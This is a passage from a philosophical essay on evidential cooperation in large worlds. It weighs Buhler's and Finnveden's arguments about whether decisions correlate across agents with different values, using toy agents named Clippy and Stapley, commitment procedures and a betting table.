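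These objections affect the ratio differently. If a change of mood can break the link between agents' decisions, d₁ and d₂ both fall, but a large number of agents can compensate as long as the two fall in proportion. The argument from common origin is more damaging because it lowers d₂ relative to d₁. Buhler said when he published the essay that it didn't necessarily reflect his current views, but the argument doesn't depend on his confidence in it.

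But a common origin doesn't guarantee common values. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* considers two groups of people concerned about the long-term future. One mainly wants to create good outcomes, and the other mainly wants to prevent bad ones, especially suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, and they share a species, much of their culture and some of their reading. Their decisions could therefore be correlated for the reasons Buhler gives, even though they want different things. Buhler's argument is stronger against trade with agents who have no history in common with humans.

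Finnveden gives arguments on both sides even for humans. The case for cooperating is almost the same whatever one's values are, which suggests that a person's decision is equally good evidence about people who share their values and people who don't. But people learn how others respond to such arguments mainly by observing them. After that, their own decision may be only weak evidence about people in general, and stronger evidence about people unusually like themselves, who probably share their values. Similarly, in the example with eighteen other choices, seeing those choices reduced d from 1/3 to 1/21.

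Overall, Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If the figure is exactly 10 per cent and the two groups are equally large, a favour is worthwhile only when others gain more than ten times what the giver loses. Clippy's original problem is then exactly at the threshold. For values chosen at random from alien civilisations, Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving them more than half the weight of one's own. He thinks correlation with AI systems is even less likely, since their minds probably differ more from ours.

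The relative number of agents who share each value can still matter to someone deciding which of their own values to act on. Suppose ten times as many agents share a person's concern about suffering as share their idea of a good future, but the first group is on average half as correlated with that person. Finnveden calculates that this would multiply the value of working against suffering by five.

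### Beliefs about correlation that nobody can check

The values of d may not be facts about the world that Clippy can get right or wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's programs, but the programs are too complicated for either to predict the other's action. Alice notices that the programs have a similar structure and concludes that she and Bob will probably choose the same action. She assigns probability p to Bob cooperating if she cooperates, and probability q to Bob cooperating if she defects.

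Which action Alice's program will produce is a mathematical fact she doesn't yet know. If it cooperates, she may find out whether p was a good estimate. But q was an estimate of what would happen if the program defected, which was mathematically impossible all along, so no later discovery can confirm or refute it. Asking whether q was right is like asking whether a theorem would still be true if a certain digit of π were different. The definition of a dependency equilibrium had the same gap, since certainty of mutual cooperation did not determine q.

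Repeated experience might not help. Suppose Alice and Bob often face similar dilemmas and each puts p at 0.3 and q at 0.1. Then d is 0.2, so both defect every time. They learn that q is low but learn nothing about p. If they had put p at 0.9, both would have cooperated and found that p was high. A logical inductor, a formal model of a reasoner that gradually improves its beliefs about mathematics, can remain stuck in mutual defection even as those beliefs become arbitrarily accurate.

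Capable agents will tend to agree about ordinary mathematics, because mistakes lead to wrong predictions. They face much less pressure to agree about cases that never occur, so they may settle on different ways of judging correlation. Agents whose way of judging it led to cooperation might do better and become more common, but nobody knows how strong that effect would be.

Connected agents can occasionally cooperate at random to see how others respond, although these experiments can disrupt cooperation that already works. Isolated agents would never see a response. An agent also cannot avoid the problem by rewriting itself as FairBot, because it would first have to judge how others would act if it did, which is another belief of the same kind.

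Buhler assumes that there is a fact about whether two decisions are linked, and thinks his conclusions would be the same if there weren't. If Clippies believe in stronger correlations than Stapleys do, their d₁ and d₂ may both be higher and the ratio unchanged. Disagreement about the ratio is a more serious problem for trade. If Clippies put it at 0.6 and Stapleys at 0.2, then with the standard payoffs, Clippies think both kinds should cooperate, while Stapleys think they would lose by cooperating.

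A deal is still possible under Finnveden's condition, since 0.6 × 0.2 × 3 × 3 is 1.08. Clippies would do the full favour, and Stapleys would do between 56 and 60 per cent of one. Each kind would have to know the other's beliefs about correlation to find terms this precise. Clippies that assumed Stapleys shared their beliefs would make staples and get nothing back, even if both kinds reasoned flawlessly from their own beliefs.

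### A commitment that leaves out the goals

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* acknowledges that agents in different universes will have different options, and may disagree about which compromise to pursue and even what counts as doing nothing. It mentions unpublished work arguing that the difference in options alone makes ECL irrelevant. It replies that agents can all consider the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on to benefit the combined values of the agents they are cooperating with.

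The reply assumes that this commitment is natural for many different agents to think of, that agents can make it, and that they are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to. If so, Clippy's commitment could be evidence that Stapley has made one too, even if the two agents have no concrete actions in common.

Finnveden describes a more detailed version, in which the shared action is deciding to follow a certain procedure. An agent looks for a plan that gives every participant an expected gain, then does its part. In calculating the gains, it takes into account how much its own use of the procedure makes others more likely to use it. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. If following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, a transfer of $2.33 from Bob would give each an expected gain of about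 $0.17. Alice and Bob make quite different choices, but both have decided to look for a fair deal.

This is a good answer to the objection that the agents have different options, but a weaker one to the argument from common origin, because a Stapley with a very different history may not respond to the case for commitment as Clippy does. The abstract description brings d₂ closer to d₁ only if both kinds of agent would accept or reject the commitment for much the same reasons. Finnveden also wonders whether a rough attempt at the procedure is good evidence that more sophisticated agents will follow a much more advanced version.

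Some agents' situations may also give them no reason to want the commitment. In another of his examples, Alice and Bob can each press a button that takes $1 from themselves and $1 from Carol and gives $3 to the other. Carol's button takes $1 from her and gives $1 to each of them. If only Alice and Bob press, they get $2 each and Carol loses $2. If all three press, Alice and Bob get $3 each and Carol loses $3. The total is then only $3, so no transfers could give Alice and Bob at least $2 each without leaving Carol with a loss. Carol would rather nobody cooperated, and her decision may be little evidence about theirs.

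Agents may also be unable to make the commitment, because intending to help others later does not ensure that one's future self will do it. Suppose that when Clippy considers the commitment, d₁ is 0.5 and d₂ is 0.3. The ratio d₂/d₁ is 0.6, so with the standard payoffs Clippy should commit. Later it must decide whether to turn a particular stock of wire into staples. This decision is mainly evidence about agents in the same specific situation, most of whom may be other Clippies. If d₂ has dropped to 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and Clippy does better by making paperclips.

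Making the staples would be some evidence that others in that position keep their commitments, but hardly any evidence about who made a commitment. The abstract choice therefore helps only if it binds the agent. A person might try to bind themselves by spending time among people with other values, hoping to become more sympathetic to them. But few distant agents would face a choice that specific, so the correlation could weaken again. A lasting change of values would also be hard to reverse if the argument for ECL turned out to be wrong.

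### Betting on correlation across values

An agent unsure whether its decisions are correlated with those of agents who have different values could treat cooperation as a bet. Buhler allows that the gains might be large even if agents with different values are a tiny share of the agents correlated with it, provided the total number is enormous or infinite. He also cites Treutlein's *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018) as a possible reason to act as if such agents exist. But a larger universe increases the losses as well as the gains, so size alone doesn't determine whether the bet is worth taking. If both are infinite, ordinary arithmetic can't compare them.

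The bet can still be a good one if the agent loses little by being wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that Clippies and Stapleys are equally common and very numerous. If correlation extends across values, d₁ and d₂ are both 0.1, and Clippy gains 0.2 by cooperating for each pair of other agents, one of each kind. If it doesn't, d₂ is 0 and Clippy loses d₁ per pair by cooperating. The table shows how probable correlation across values has to be for the bet to be good.

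| d₁ if correlation stops at shared values | Required probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 60% |

Buhler's two objections therefore have opposite effects on this bet. If decisions are very fragile, Clippy's choice is weak evidence even of what other Clippies will do, so a slim chance that Stapleys will also cooperate can be enough to justify cooperating. But if a common origin strongly and reliably links the decisions of agents with the same values, Clippies throughout the universe will repeat a mistaken decision to cooperate.
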